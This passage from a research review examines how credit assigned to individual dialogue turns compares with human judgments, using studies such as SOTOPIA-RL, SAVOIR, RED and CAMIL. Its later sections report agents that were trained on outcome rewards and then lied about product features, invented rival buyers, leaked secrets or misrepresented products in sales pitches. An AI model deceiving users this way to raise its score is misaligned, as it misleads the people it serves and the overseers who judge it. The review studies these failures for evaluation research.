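A randomised experiment can separate the effect of a turn's content from the effect of its position. In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) had 257 people complete three tasks with a prototype banking and insurance chatbot. Participants were randomly assigned to have the chatbot fail to understand them in the first, second or third task, or in none. The more recent the failure, the less they trusted the chatbot overall. Their trust in it for a particular task recovered once it had completed a later task successfully.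 Every group with a failure had the same number of failures, so the order must have made the difference. The experiment measured trust, which may behave differently from satisfaction, but it is the best evidence here that an identical fault does more harm when it comes late.

Chu and colleagues used a weighted average of turn ratings to predict which of two dialogues the same user had rated higher. The predictions were best when early turns, rather than later ones, had more weight. Weighting by position raised accuracy from 64.6% to 67.1% with outside annotators' turn ratings, and from 86.3% to 87.4% with the users' own. These gains are small, and searching for the best weights would produce some improvement by itself, although position helped more than a random feature did. The dialogues had only about three agent turns, and the first reply may often have answered the main question. Users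 also rated every turn just before rating the whole dialogue, which probably reminded them of how it began.

*Cascade or Recency* (2020) built measures of search quality that give extra weight to recent queries. According to *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024), these measures correlated with satisfaction more strongly than the alternatives they were tested against. *Cascade or Recency* also found that the influence of recency varied greatly with the difficulty and complexity of the task, so a single correction for recency is unlikely to suit every kind of conversation.

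### Telling bias from a real effect of endings

Suppose a user's score, on a scale from 1 to 5, is 40% the average quality of the turns, 40% the quality of the last turn and 20% the quality of the worst turn. Five turns of quality 4 give a score of 4. If turn 2 drops to 2, the score is 0.4 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.44. If turn 5 drops to 2 instead, the score is 0.4 × 3.6 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.64. The same drop therefore lowers the score by 0.56 at turn 2 and by 1.36 at turn 5. If turn 2 has already dropped to 2, the same drop at turn 3 lowers the score by only 0.16 more, because the quality of the worst turn is still 2.

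Credit that gives the late lapse more than twice as much blame as the early one is therefore score-faithful for this user. Judges who rate the turn on its own would mark it down by 2 points in either position. Researchers can't tell from the judges' marks or the credit whether the extra blame is justified. They need to know how people's scores change when the lapse moves.

Researchers can test whether credit follows content, position or the score by preparing three versions of a conversation made of independent requests: one with no lapse, one with an early lapse and one with a late lapse. Each participant takes part in or reads only one version, chosen at random, and scores it. Other people judge the individual turns. The redistribution method then divides each version's average score among its turns. The table compares three invented methods, using the figures from the example.

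| Change compared with no lapse | Early lapse | Late lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' score | −0.56 | −1.36 |
| Judges' mark for the turn | −2 | −2 |
| Credit from method A | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Credit from method B | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Credit from method C | −0.2 | −1.8 |

Method A follows the participants' scores closely. Method B matches the judges by assigning the lapse the same blame in both places, but it misses the effect of the ending. Method C correctly assigns more blame to the late lapse, but it assigns nine times as much when the scores justify a factor of about 2.4. Methods A and C would both look biased without the scores for each version, and the judges' ratings are needed to rule out the possibility that the late lapse was simply worse.

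The experiment can be small. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, about 25 participants per version give an 80% chance of detecting the 0.8-point difference between the early and late lapses. Detecting a difference half that size takes about 100 per version.

When new scores are too expensive, the earlier tests can narrow down the explanation for a method that learns from scores.

| Reason for late credit | Judges' marks | People's scores when the order changes | Credit after training on shuffled scores |
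|---|---|---|---|
| Late turns are better | Rise towards the end | Stay the same | No longer favours late turns |
| People give endings more weight | Level | Change | No longer favours late turns |
| A remainder or discounting | Level | Stay the same | Still favours late turns |

Delayed prediction doesn't fit this scheme, because a predictor trained on shuffled scores no longer reacts to the user's good news. Researchers can recognise it when credit arrives one turn after the reply that earned it. These causes can also occur together, and then the size of each effect matters more than its presence.

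The shuffling test doesn't help with a language model that works from a prompt. Its training data may have covered the peak-end rule, so it may give endings extra weight whatever the score is. If its users rate conversations that way, its credit will be roughly right on average but wrong for users who judge by the whole conversation. Giving the model false scores shows whether its credit changes with the score, and the experiment with a moving lapse shows whether the extra weight it gives endings matches how users rate.

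Researchers could also vary when participants give their score, asking half of them at once and the other half a day later. *Does network quality matter?* (2018), a field study of mobile network users, notes that peak-end effects apply less when people rate an experience long afterward. If the late lapse lowers the delayed scores much less than the immediate ones, part of its effect came from being fresh in memory. Credit based on the immediate scores would then match those scores but not what users thought the next day.

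## What published comparisons found

Researchers have published few comparisons of inferred credit with human judgments of individual turns, and those described here lack most of the controls from the preceding sections. The SOTOPIA-RL study comes closest to a proper test, because people labeled the same utterances that the language model did. In two other studies, people judged credit that a method had already assigned. Research on customer service has produced far more human labels, but most record what the customer felt, not how well the assistant replied. The human checks in *EIBench* and in Kang and colleagues' study didn't concern turn credit.

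### Four annotators and GPT-4o on the same utterances

Yu and colleagues had four people label every utterance in 20 conversations. They calculated the Pearson correlation between each pair of annotators and between each annotator and GPT-4o.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 2 | 0.81 | | | |
| Annotator 3 | 0.93 | 0.74 | | |
| Annotator 4 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | |
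| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The average correlation is 0.82 across the six pairs of human annotators and 0.71 between GPT-4o and the four annotators. Dividing 0.71 by √0.82 corrects for the annotators' individual errors and gives about 0.78. Squaring that shows that roughly 61% of the variance in GPT-4o's labels is explained by what the annotators' labels have in common. The other 39% could be noise or a consistent preference of GPT-4o's. The preference would be worse, because the agent would learn it in training.

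The same correlations show how well GPT-4o could replace one of the annotators. The next table puts everyone's labels on the same scale, then leaves out one annotator at a time and averages the labels of the other three.

| Annotator left out | Correlation of that annotator with the other three | Correlation of GPT-4o with the same three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
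| 4 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o agreed with the group almost as well as annotator 2 did, but clearly less well than the other annotators. That is a good result for an automatic labeler, though Yu and colleagues had refined the prompt using earlier human annotations.

The people who labeled utterances for Yu and colleagues agreed surprisingly closely. By comparison, ratings of chatbot turns by Deriu and Cieliebak's judges had a median correlation of only 0.40. Those judges rated general quality, which may be harder to judge than contribution to a stated goal. Practice may also have helped. Before a separate evaluation of whole conversations, Yu and colleagues had four internal annotators score five practice conversations, discuss their differences and settle on consensus scores. If the same people labeled the utterances, they already shared a standard.

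The paper doesn't state whether the correlations pool utterances from different conversations. Pooling could have raised all the figures. For example, if 40% of the variance in both sets of labels lay between conversations and the conversation averages correlated at 0.95, GPT-4o's pooled correlation of 0.71 would correspond to (0.71 − 0.4 × 0.95) / 0.6 = 0.55 within conversations. The annotators' 0.82 would correspond to 0.73.

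Even a high correlation within conversations could come from simply scoring substantive utterances above greetings and goodbyes. Conversations in this setting average about 14 turns, so each agent speaks about seven times, including some greetings and goodbyes. In the invented example below, a rule gives 1 to every utterance with some substance and 0 to the rest.

| | Greeting | Request | Small concession | Main offer | Details | Thanks | Goodbye |
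|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.88, although the rule doesn't distinguish the main offer from the small concession. A rule based only on position, giving 1 to the second through fifth utterances, would do equally well here. Yu and colleagues report neither baseline, nor any control for position. They prompt GPT-4o to give 0 to utterances without impact and at most 1 to anything said after the goal has been reached, so it probably separates courtesies from substance well. It is harder to tell whether it also ranks the substantive utterances correctly. Researchers could find out by recalculating the correlations without the greetings and goodbyes.

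The prompt contains the conversation, the agent's goal and background, and a description of what to evaluate, but not the conversation's score. GPT-4o therefore rates how much each utterance mattered without the score, and multiplying by the score afterwards can't change the order of the utterances. The study tests how well GPT-4o identifies important utterances in a transcript, but it can't show that the score helped to find them.

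GPT-4o's goal scores for whole conversations also contain errors. In the separate evaluation, they correlated with human scores at 0.67, 0.75 and 0.87 for agents trained in three different ways, with 28 conversations each. The final reward combines these errors with those in the utterance labels.

The estimate of 0.71 is also imprecise because it comes from only twenty conversations. If each conversation contributed ten labels with a within-conversation correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example of sampling designs, the 200 labels would carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. The 95% interval would then run from about 0.57 to 0.81.

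Finally, the comparison covers only GPT-4o's offline labels. The paper reports no human check of the turn reward model's scores for individual utterances. If the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.7 with GPT-4o's labels, and its errors were unrelated to the annotators' views, its correlation with an annotator would be about 0.7 × 0.71, or 0.50.

### Experts choosing between two sets of credit

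*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on the same social scenarios but calculates credit differently. The method removes some of an agent's utterances from a conversation, along with the partner's replies to them, and has two language models continue from what remains. The average score of the continuations is the value of the utterances that were kept. An utterance's credit is its *Shapley value*, which is how much adding the utterance raises this value, averaged over every order in which the utterances could be added. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method samples up to 200 combinations, runs two continuations of each and estimates the credits by regression.

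In the paper's example, Mia wants to finish a level of her video game, while Benjamin wants help with a speech. The continuations average 5 when none of Mia's utterances remain and 8 when all four do.

| Mia's utterance | Shapley value | Credit after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Says she needs to win the game | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Promises to help with the speech afterwards | 0.8 | 4.17 |
| Offers to finish in five minutes and write an outline | 1.5 | 10 |
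| Closes the deal | 0.3 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to 3, the difference between 8 and 5. Before training the reward model on these values, Feng and colleagues rescale them so that the lowest credit in each conversation becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10. The closing utterance therefore gets 0, even though it helped slightly. Even in a conversation where every utterance was excellent, one of them would get 0.

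The credit depends on how deleting an utterance changes the conversation. If Mia's second utterance is deleted, her third refines an offer she never made, and the continuation depends on how the models handle the gap. A person judging how much a turn helped usually imagines replacing it with another reasonable reply, not deleting it. So the credit could accurately measure the effect of deletion and still differ from human judgments of contribution.

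Feng and colleagues showed five expert annotators the scores that their own reward model and the SOTOPIA-RL reward model gave to individual utterances in 14 hard scenarios. The annotators judged which model assigned credit more fairly, with higher scores for utterances that contributed to the goal, and which better identified utterances that laid the groundwork for later success.

| Question | Preferred SAVOIR | Preferred SOTOPIA-RL | Neither |
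|---|---|---|---|
| Fairer credit | 67.1% | 15.7% | 17.1% |
| Better at finding groundwork | 62.9% | 15.7% | 21.4% |

These percentages are consistent with 70 answers per question, one from each expert for each scenario. On fairness, that means 47 for SAVOIR, 11 for SOTOPIA-RL and 12 for neither. Of the 58 answers that expressed a preference, 81% favored SAVOIR. The experts agreed moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52). If that figure is treated as the correlation between answers about the same scenario, the 70 answers are equivalent to about 23 independent ones. A rough 95% interval for the 81% then runs from 63% to 99%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

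Judges who prefer one set of displayed scores provide much weaker evidence for it than judges who assign similar scores without seeing them. A person who sees a score can usually think of a reason for it. Mendonça and colleagues' annotators shifted their judgments in this way after reading GPT-4's comments. In one example from the SAVOIR paper, Sophia has back pain and wants to sleep in a separate bed without hurting her partner Eli. After he offers to find a mattress topper and extra pillows, she thanks him and asks for separate beds. SAVOIR rates her reply as neutral, and the paper's explanation is that asking right after his offers could feel like a rejection. That is plausible, but a judge who hadn't seen the rating might just as plausibly give the reply a high mark, since she is kind to Eli and makes the request she came to make.

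The comparison is also relative. Careful experts would tend to prefer a reward model that ordered 55% of utterance pairs correctly over one that ordered 45% correctly, although the first would be barely better than chance. A single preference for a whole conversation doesn't show which utterances either model got right, so researchers can't use these answers to calculate within-dialogue agreement or look for a pattern by position.

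The second question may favor SAVOIR, because Feng and colleagues built it to find utterances that enable later success. They don't mention hiding which model produced which scores. Even without labels, the rescaling might have made one model identifiable, since a reward model trained on credits that run from 0 to 10 in every conversation may spread its scores more widely.

The experts could have provided stronger evidence with little more work. At about seven utterances per agent, the 14 scenarios contain roughly 100 utterances. Each expert could have marked how important each utterance was before seeing any scores, and the researchers could then have compared both reward models against those marks.

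Training results also don't show which method assigns better credit to turns. With GPT-4o as the conversation partner, the SAVOIR agent scored 7.18 for reaching its goals on the hard scenarios. SOTOPIA-RL scored 6.68 when Feng and colleagues retrained it on their own hardware, but Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for it in that setting, which would reduce the difference to 0.01.

### Annotators who saw only one set of credit

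An older study asked an even easier question. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, divide the score of a single response among its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. They use an existing reward model to score the response after each token and give the token the resulting change:

r_t = R(x, y_≤t) − R(x, y_≤t−1)

Here x is the prompt, y_≤t is the response up to token t, and R is the reward model's score. This is the idea behind RUDDER, but with the reward model replacing a specially trained forecaster. In the paper's example, someone asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the "Yes" that begins the response gets the largest share of the credit.

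Li and colleagues asked 20 people to judge token rewards rather than label them, because nobody has correct rewards for individual tokens and a response can contain more than 1,000 tokens. Each annotator answered ten questions. For each one, they saw a context, a response and its token rewards, and were asked to judge whether the rewards were reasonable, "focusing solely on the most important words". They judged 97% of the reward sequences reasonable.

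The 97% figure is almost impossible to interpret without a comparison. It would mean very little if the same annotators had also called 90% of scrambled rewards reasonable, but a lot if they had accepted only 20%. Li and colleagues had a suitable comparison in the same paper, a method that divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights, but they didn't include its credit in the questionnaire. Replacing half of the ten questions with scrambled credit or credit from that method would have taken no extra annotator time.

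The instruction to look only at the most important words makes approval even easier. A sequence could be approved because "Yes" had a high reward, even if the rewards for the rest of the sentence were arbitrary. Similarly, one obviously decisive turn in a dialogue can make a whole set of turn rewards look sensible.

Another experiment in the paper is relevant to how much accuracy matters. Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. At the strongest setting, the noise had the same standard deviation as the rewards, so the noisy rewards would correlate with the originals at only 1/√2, or about 0.71, excluding the last token. Training with them still gave better results than training with a single reward at the end.

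Training can therefore improve even when the credit is quite inaccurate. Li and colleagues had expected this because they build on RUDDER's theorem that redistributing rewards without changing their total leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The result may not hold for dialogue methods that train on each turn separately, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Customer sentiment learned from satisfaction ratings

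The largest comparison with human judgments in dialogue uses chats from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site where customers can rate the service after chatting with sellers' staff. In *Using Customer Service Dialogues for Satisfaction Analysis with Context-Assisted Multiple Instance Learning*, Song, Bing and colleagues (2019) trained a model called CAMIL on those ratings alone. It predicts whether each customer utterance is negative, neutral or positive, then combines the predictions into a weighted average that should match the rating. They also had every utterance labeled for sentiment and used these labels only for testing.

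The two collections contain 10,000 conversations about clothes and 3,540 about makeup, with about 26 utterances per conversation. Around 170,000 customer utterances are labeled, roughly a tenth of them in the test sets. This design is close to what is needed for checking turn credit, because the model is trained on one rating per conversation and tested against human labels that weren't used in training. But the labels are for customer utterances, so they can't directly show whether the model would credit the right staff replies.

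The results also look less impressive beside simple baselines. The table uses the *F1 score*, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. *Macro F1* averages the F1 scores for the three kinds of sentiment, so rare kinds count as much as common ones.

| | Clothes | Makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CAMIL | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy, always "neutral" | 79% | 72% |
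| Macro F1, CAMIL | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Macro F1, always "neutral" | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Macro F1, rating copied to every utterance | about 0.57 | about 0.48 |
| F1 for negative utterances, CAMIL | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| F1 for negative utterances, rating copied | about 0.53 | about 0.49 |

Most customer utterances are neutral, so a rule that labels every utterance neutral is almost as accurate as CAMIL on clothes and more accurate on makeup. But the rule never identifies an unhappy customer, which lowers its macro F1.

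Copying the conversation's rating is a tougher baseline. It labels every utterance negative if the customer was unsatisfied, positive if the customer was well satisfied and neutral otherwise. Like flat credit, it can't distinguish between utterances in the same conversation. It still does fairly well, because in clothes conversations 44% of unsatisfied customers' utterances were negative, compared with 1% of well-satisfied customers' utterances. The figures for this baseline are rough because they assume that satisfied and unsatisfied customers wrote the same number of utterances, which the paper's totals suggest isn't quite true.

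CAMIL's lead over the copied rating is small for negative utterances, the ones a developer would most want to find. The baseline has an advantage because it uses the true rating, which CAMIL had to predict and got right in about 78% of conversations. The baseline is the appropriate comparison for a redistribution method, which is given the score. Agreement within conversations would show how much CAMIL learned about individual utterances, but Song and colleagues report only results pooled over conversations.

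*A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff and Service Satisfaction Analysis* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2021) used the same two collections for a model that also predicts when a chatbot should hand a conversation over to a person. The model's macro F1 for sentiment was 0.71 on clothes, higher than CAMIL's, and 0.58 on makeup, lower than CAMIL's. It was slightly better than CAMIL at finding negative utterances in both, with F1 scores of 0.58 and 0.55. This test is less independent than CAMIL's because, although the model was not trained on the sentiment labels, it was trained on human labels showing where a handover was needed, and one reason for a handover is that the customer has expressed a negative emotion.

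These handover labels could be useful for checking the credit given to assistant turns, because they cover both speakers. In one example, a customer with dull skin asks which product to choose. The chatbot answers that the best choice is whichever suits her and suggests ordering one to try. The annotators marked this reply and the customer's next two messages, which are angry, as points where a person should take over. In all, they marked 16,921 utterances in the clothes conversations and 7,668 in the makeup conversations, with agreement (kappa) of 0.85 or higher.

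A redistribution method that had never trained on these labels could divide each customer's rating among the assistant's replies. Researchers could then test whether the marked replies get less credit than the others in the same conversation. Liu and colleagues' model paid most attention to the chatbot's unhelpful reply in this example, but a single example can't show how often it does so.

### Step labels in mathematics and agent failures

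Research on mathematical reasoning has tested inferred credit on a larger scale. Experts can usually agree on whether a written step in a solution is correct. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) has a language model finish a solution several times from a given step, then labels the step by whether those continuations reach the right answer. On 160 steps from grade-school problems, these labels matched human labels up to 86% of the time. However, many steps in such solutions are correct, so labeling every step correct might also match the human labels often.

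*ProcessBench* (2024) is a harder test, with 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest mistake or confirmed that there was none. Its score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's inferred labels scored 31.5, and one trained on human step labels scored 56.5. The two started from different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the Qwen team, made a fairer comparison and also found that labels inferred from continuations were worse for training models to locate mistakes than human labels or a language model's judgments.

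Continuations measure the chance of success from a given step, which is the quantity required for score-faithful credit, while the experts judge whether the step itself is correct. The two can differ because a model can make a mistake and still reach the right answer, or write a correct step and fail later, and this difference matters for dialogue. The Qwen team got better results by keeping only the examples where the continuations and the language model judge agreed on where the mistake was.

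The two kinds of credit probably differ more in dialogue than in mathematics. Yu and colleagues argue that a correct answer in mathematics usually requires correct steps, whereas a misleading claim can help someone win a negotiation. Poor agreement in mathematics is therefore a reason to suspect poor agreement in dialogue, but good agreement there would be weak evidence of good agreement in dialogue.

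Human-labeled agent failures are closer to conversations, because several agents often exchange messages. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. The best of the methods it tested identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Methods have since improved, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reached 47.6% for the step on a human-labeled set, but the results can't be compared directly because the language models and run lengths differ.

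This research has also examined position more closely than dialogue research has. The clearest example is Xu and Gao's finding that always guessing the last step could beat GPT-4.1. But these methods look for a single decisive mistake in a run that failed. A conversation that a user scored 6 out of 10 may have several good turns and several mediocre ones, and finding the worst turn wouldn't show how to divide the credit among the rest.

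### What researchers have measured about recency

The Taobao studies offer some evidence that late utterances matter for the customer's rating. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of combining their model's assessments of individual customer utterances into a prediction of the rating. The table shows how often each method predicted the correct satisfaction level out of three.

| How the model combines the utterances | Clothes | Makeup |
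|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Last customer utterance only | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Learned weights, without the position weighting | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| Learned weights, with the position weighting | 79.5% | 80.8% |

The last utterance alone predicted the rating slightly better than the average of all utterances, but this difference could be chance. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.3 percentage points for clothes (about 1,000 test conversations) and 2.2 for makeup (about 350). The model's assessment of the last utterance can also draw on everything said before it, so "last only" doesn't mean that the model ignored the rest of the conversation.

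The position weighting gave a larger improvement. It gives more weight to signs late in a conversation that a handover was needed. In a conversation of 26 utterances, the last has about 2.6 times the weight of the first before the model's learned attention adjusts the weights. Liu and colleagues added the position weighting because customers whose conversations needed a handover late tended to give lower ratings.

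Song and colleagues also found that a customer's mood at the start poorly predicts the final rating. On the makeup conversations, predictions based on the opening sentiment were right 43% of the time, compared with 78.5% for CAMIL and a third for guessing.

These results concern how well utterances predict a rating. A late complaint may be about an earlier reply, as in the refund session, so a model that gives late utterances more weight may predict ratings better and still assign the low reward to the wrong turn.

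None of the dialogue studies in this section measured recency bias in the credit itself. None compared average credit with average human marks at each position, reported a partial correlation with position held constant, or tested whether credit changes when the same turn is moved to a different position. The size and direction of the bias in current methods are therefore unknown.

The effect of an utterance's position on its inferred reward may well differ between methods. Liu and colleagues' weighting favors late utterances by design, while Yu and colleagues' prompt limits the labels of some late utterances. For example, two people might agree to share a blanket on a cold night, and one might then clear up a misunderstanding that would have undone the agreement. If GPT-4o classifies the goal as already reached, the prompt limits that utterance's label to 1, though a human judge might find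 it as important as the original offer. Yu and colleagues have published the labels that GPT-4o assigned to their training conversations, so anyone can plot them by position. Checking whether the late labels are too low would require ratings from people who weren't given the same rule.

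## When credit and human judgments disagree

If a method gives a turn high credit and a human judge rates it low, either could be wrong. The conversation score that the method divides among the turns could also be wrong, or the credit and the rating may measure different things. Another label or test can usually show which explanation is right.

A large disagreement between credit and human marks may be noise. Suppose a judge marked a turn 2 points below the average for its dialogue. If the marks have a within-dialogue reliability of 0.43, as in the earlier example, equally good judges would on average put that turn only 0.43 × 2 = 0.86 points below. Turns picked for large disagreements are also more likely than others to reflect careless marks or unusual runs of the method. Before looking for a deeper cause, researchers should therefore rerun the method and have new judges rate these turns,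 mixed with turns on which credit and marks agreed.

### Four disagreements

A user wants a laptop for a daughter who is starting college, and the assistant asks what software her course requires. A human judge gives this dull question 2 out of 5. The method gives it the most credit in the conversation, because the answer ruled out machines that wouldn't have worked. The judge made a mistake only if the instructions asked how much the turn contributed to the outcome. If they asked how good the turn was, the researchers chose the wrong kind of rating for checking this credit.

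Researchers can test whether the question deserves its credit by replacing it with a competent alternative, such as an immediate recommendation, and continuing the conversation many times from each. For example, if 80% of 60 continuations succeed after the question and 55% of 60 succeed after the recommendation, the question helped. The difference is 25 percentage points, give or take 16. If the rates are about equal, perhaps because users mention the software anyway, the credit is wrong.

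Suppose the assistant writes, "Great choice, I'm happy to help!" The judge gives this turn a 4 and the method gives it no credit. If the judge was rating contribution, they probably mistook warmth for progress. If the method had instead given the turn a lot of credit, the credit would more likely be wrong, as with "Glad to help" in the printer example. Replacing the turn with a neutral one and collecting new scores would help show whether the judge or the method is right. But removing one courtesy may change nothing even if users dislike a conversation with none at all, so researchers also need a version with every courtesy removed. If the score falls only in that version, the courtesies helped jointly, and zero credit for each of them is too low.

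Some turns look good to both the user and the judge until their consequences appear. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that advise shoppers. In one example, a customer needs a screen with 8K resolution, and the assistant falsely says that two of the products have it. A customer who believes this may give a high rating before the product arrives. A judge who reads only the transcript will probably rate the turn highly too, and credit calculated by dividing the customer's rating among the turns will probably also be high. The credit and the human judgment disagree only when another judge checks the product list. The error is in the conversation score, because the customer gave it too early.

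In one experiment, 200 people rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| Assistant trained on | First rating (1 to 5) | Second rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two assistants get nearly the same first ratings. A later score from the same user and a check of the assistant's claims against the facts would settle such a case. Testing the redistribution method alone can't reveal the problem, because the method may divide the first rating perfectly among the turns.

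In the last case, a seller invents a rival buyer and gets a higher price. *EvoEmo* (2025), a study of bargaining agents optimised for their payoff, describes this lie as rational for an agent that gains from it and faces no penalty for its methods. The turn gets high credit but a low mark from the judge. If continuations with and without the claim confirm that it raised the price, the credit is score-faithful and the judge is right to object. The fault is then in the conversation score, which rewards the higher price without penalising the lie.

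A label for whether the claim was true settles the disagreement, because honest hard bargaining can look like manipulation. Feng and colleagues describe a phone sale in which the buyer threatens to look elsewhere unless the seller accepts $480. If he means it, a judge who calls the threat manipulative is wrong. The seller had earlier mentioned another buyer interested at $550. No such buyer appears in the scenario's description, and the seller has six phones, so she could sell to both. A judge would need her private information to tell whether she was bluffing.

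### Whether turn agreement is necessary

Yu and colleagues argue that human alignment of the turn labels is "not strictly necessary" if both people and language models confirm that training on the labels improves the agent. They have a good case. Users see only the agent, never the labels. The experiment with noisy token rewards showed that training can tolerate quite inaccurate credit. Judges can also undervalue useful turns such as the dull question, and credit that matched their judgments would teach the agent to ask fewer of these questions. A developer with a limited budget may therefore learn more from having people compare whole conversations from the old and new agents than from having them judge individual turns.

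Yu and colleagues also checked whether the improvement depended on the choice of evaluator or conversation partner. Their agent beat the imitation model by 0.86 to 1.49 points under all five language models they used as evaluators, and it also did better with all five conversation partners.

A counterargument is that such checks find only the problems they measure. SOTOPIA-RL's own results include an example. GPT-4o also scored how well each agent kept its character's secret, from −10 for leaking a critical secret to 0 for revealing nothing. The table shows the results for all 90 scenarios.

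| Agent | Goal score | Secret-keeping | Average of all seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 7.80 | −0.09 | 3.55 |
| Trained on goal credit | 8.11 | −0.06 | 3.80 |
| Trained on combined credit | 8.57 | −0.61 | 3.94 |

The agent with the best goal score and the best average was much worse at keeping secrets. It scored −0.61, which is what one complete leak in every 16 conversations would produce. This is unlikely to be chance, because three other weightings of the same three kinds of credit gave −0.74, −1.18 and −1.31. The human raters scored only goal completion, so their scores couldn't show the problem. Separate safety tests showed no deterioration, but they covered only toxic text and moral questions. Human judges could mark the turns that reveal a secret in the training conversations, and researchers could then check whether those turns had received high credit.

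Human approval of the final product can miss unwanted behaviour too. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained language models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Real people then chose a trained model's pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in 2.60% of the trained model's pitches, up from 2.28%. This is a relative increase of 14%, but only from about 23 to 27 pitches out of 1,024, which is weak evidence by itself. The changes were larger but mixed for social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts for one model and fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for another. The experiment didn't use turn credit, but it shows why asking which pitch would sell better is a poor test for false claims.

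Rewarding outcomes doesn't always increase deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model with an incentive to deceive did so 51% of the time before further training. Training that favoured the business raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, which was not a statistically clear change. Fine-tuning towards honesty with an outcome reward lowered the rate to 40%.

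Yu and colleagues' argument therefore holds if the final evaluation covers every behaviour the developer would object to. Developers seldom know all of these behaviours in advance, and reading turns is a good way to discover them. One compromise that takes little work is to have judges read 100 turns drawn at random from those with the highest credit and flag any that the assistant should not learn to repeat. If they flag none, the share of such turns among those with the highest credit is probably below 3%.

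### Judging a turn by what followed or by what it made possible

How much of the conversation a judge should read depends partly on how much the ending reveals. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o's labels, described in the first section, the agent trained on labels based on the full episode scored 7.81, and the one trained on labels based on the preceding dialogue scored 6.69. The gap of 1.12 is more than four times the standard error of about 0.24 estimated earlier.

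But 7.81 is the score of the agent trained on combined credit, and Yu and colleagues don't state whether the labels from the preceding dialogue also combined all three kinds. If those labels covered only the goal, the fair comparison is with the agent trained on goal credit, which scored 7.21, and the gap shrinks to 0.52. The prompt for full-episode labels also includes an instruction to consider the other agent's response. If Yu and colleagues kept that instruction for the labels from the preceding dialogue, GPT-4o couldn't follow it, because the response didn't exist yet.

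A judge who sees only the dialogue so far has the same information GPT-4o had when it was given only the preceding dialogue. Such a judge may miss the value of a turn that helps later, so low agreement with these judges isn't enough to reject offline credit. If the credit agrees much better with the same judges' ratings after they read the ending, hindsight explains the difference. The GPT-4o experiment doesn't show that human foresight is useless, though, because people may predict a listener's reaction better than GPT-4o did.

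Credit assigned in hindsight can also reflect luck. Suppose an offer leads to agreement and a score of 9 in 70% of possible continuations, and to refusal and a score of 2 in the rest. Because SOTOPIA-RL's credit scales with the recorded score, the offer can get up to 9 if the partner agreed but at most 2 if the partner refused. Feng and colleagues call this retrospective attribution and argue for prospective valuation, which considers what an utterance makes possible. Averaged over its continuations, the offer is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9, whether or not this partner agreed.

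They tested the idea by adding the two parts of SAVOIR separately.

| Method | Goal score on hard scenarios |
|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-RL, as rerun by Feng and colleagues | 6.68 |
| Average over continuations, without Shapley values | 6.89 |
| Shapley values, without continuations | 6.96 |
| Both | 7.18 |

If these scores vary as much as Yu and colleagues' did, the gain of 0.21 from continuations alone is smaller than its standard error. The version with only Shapley values is also hard to interpret, because Feng and colleagues write that it uses the final outcome as the value of each group of utterances. Taken literally, this gives every group the same value, which would make all credits within a conversation equal. The argument against rewarding luck is sound, but these results are weak evidence that prospective credit trains better agents.

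In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose keeping outcomes out of the reward altogether. An overseer rates how useful each step seems for the future, and training rewards the agent for that step alone. The agent then gains nothing from setting up a trick that succeeds several steps later. When they replaced the overseer's rating with the result of letting a frozen agent finish the task, the unwanted behaviour returned. SAVOIR's credit also depends on simulated continuations, so it could reward a turn that prepares a later manipulation. The risk may be smaller with SAVOIR, because Feng and colleagues calculate the credit before reinforcement learning starts and the agent can't adapt its turns to the continuations directly.

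Farquhar and colleagues apply the same objection to *RLHS*, which shows evaluators simulated outcomes. They concede that their own method can't stop a single misleading reply that the overseer likes, and that it may miss good moves that no overseer would foresee. They don't recommend the method for current systems.

When judges rate turns both before and after reading the end of the dialogue, a turn whose rating rises from low to high could be a dull but useful question or a manipulation that worked. Checking whether the turn was honest distinguishes the two.

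### Mixing human labels with inferred credit

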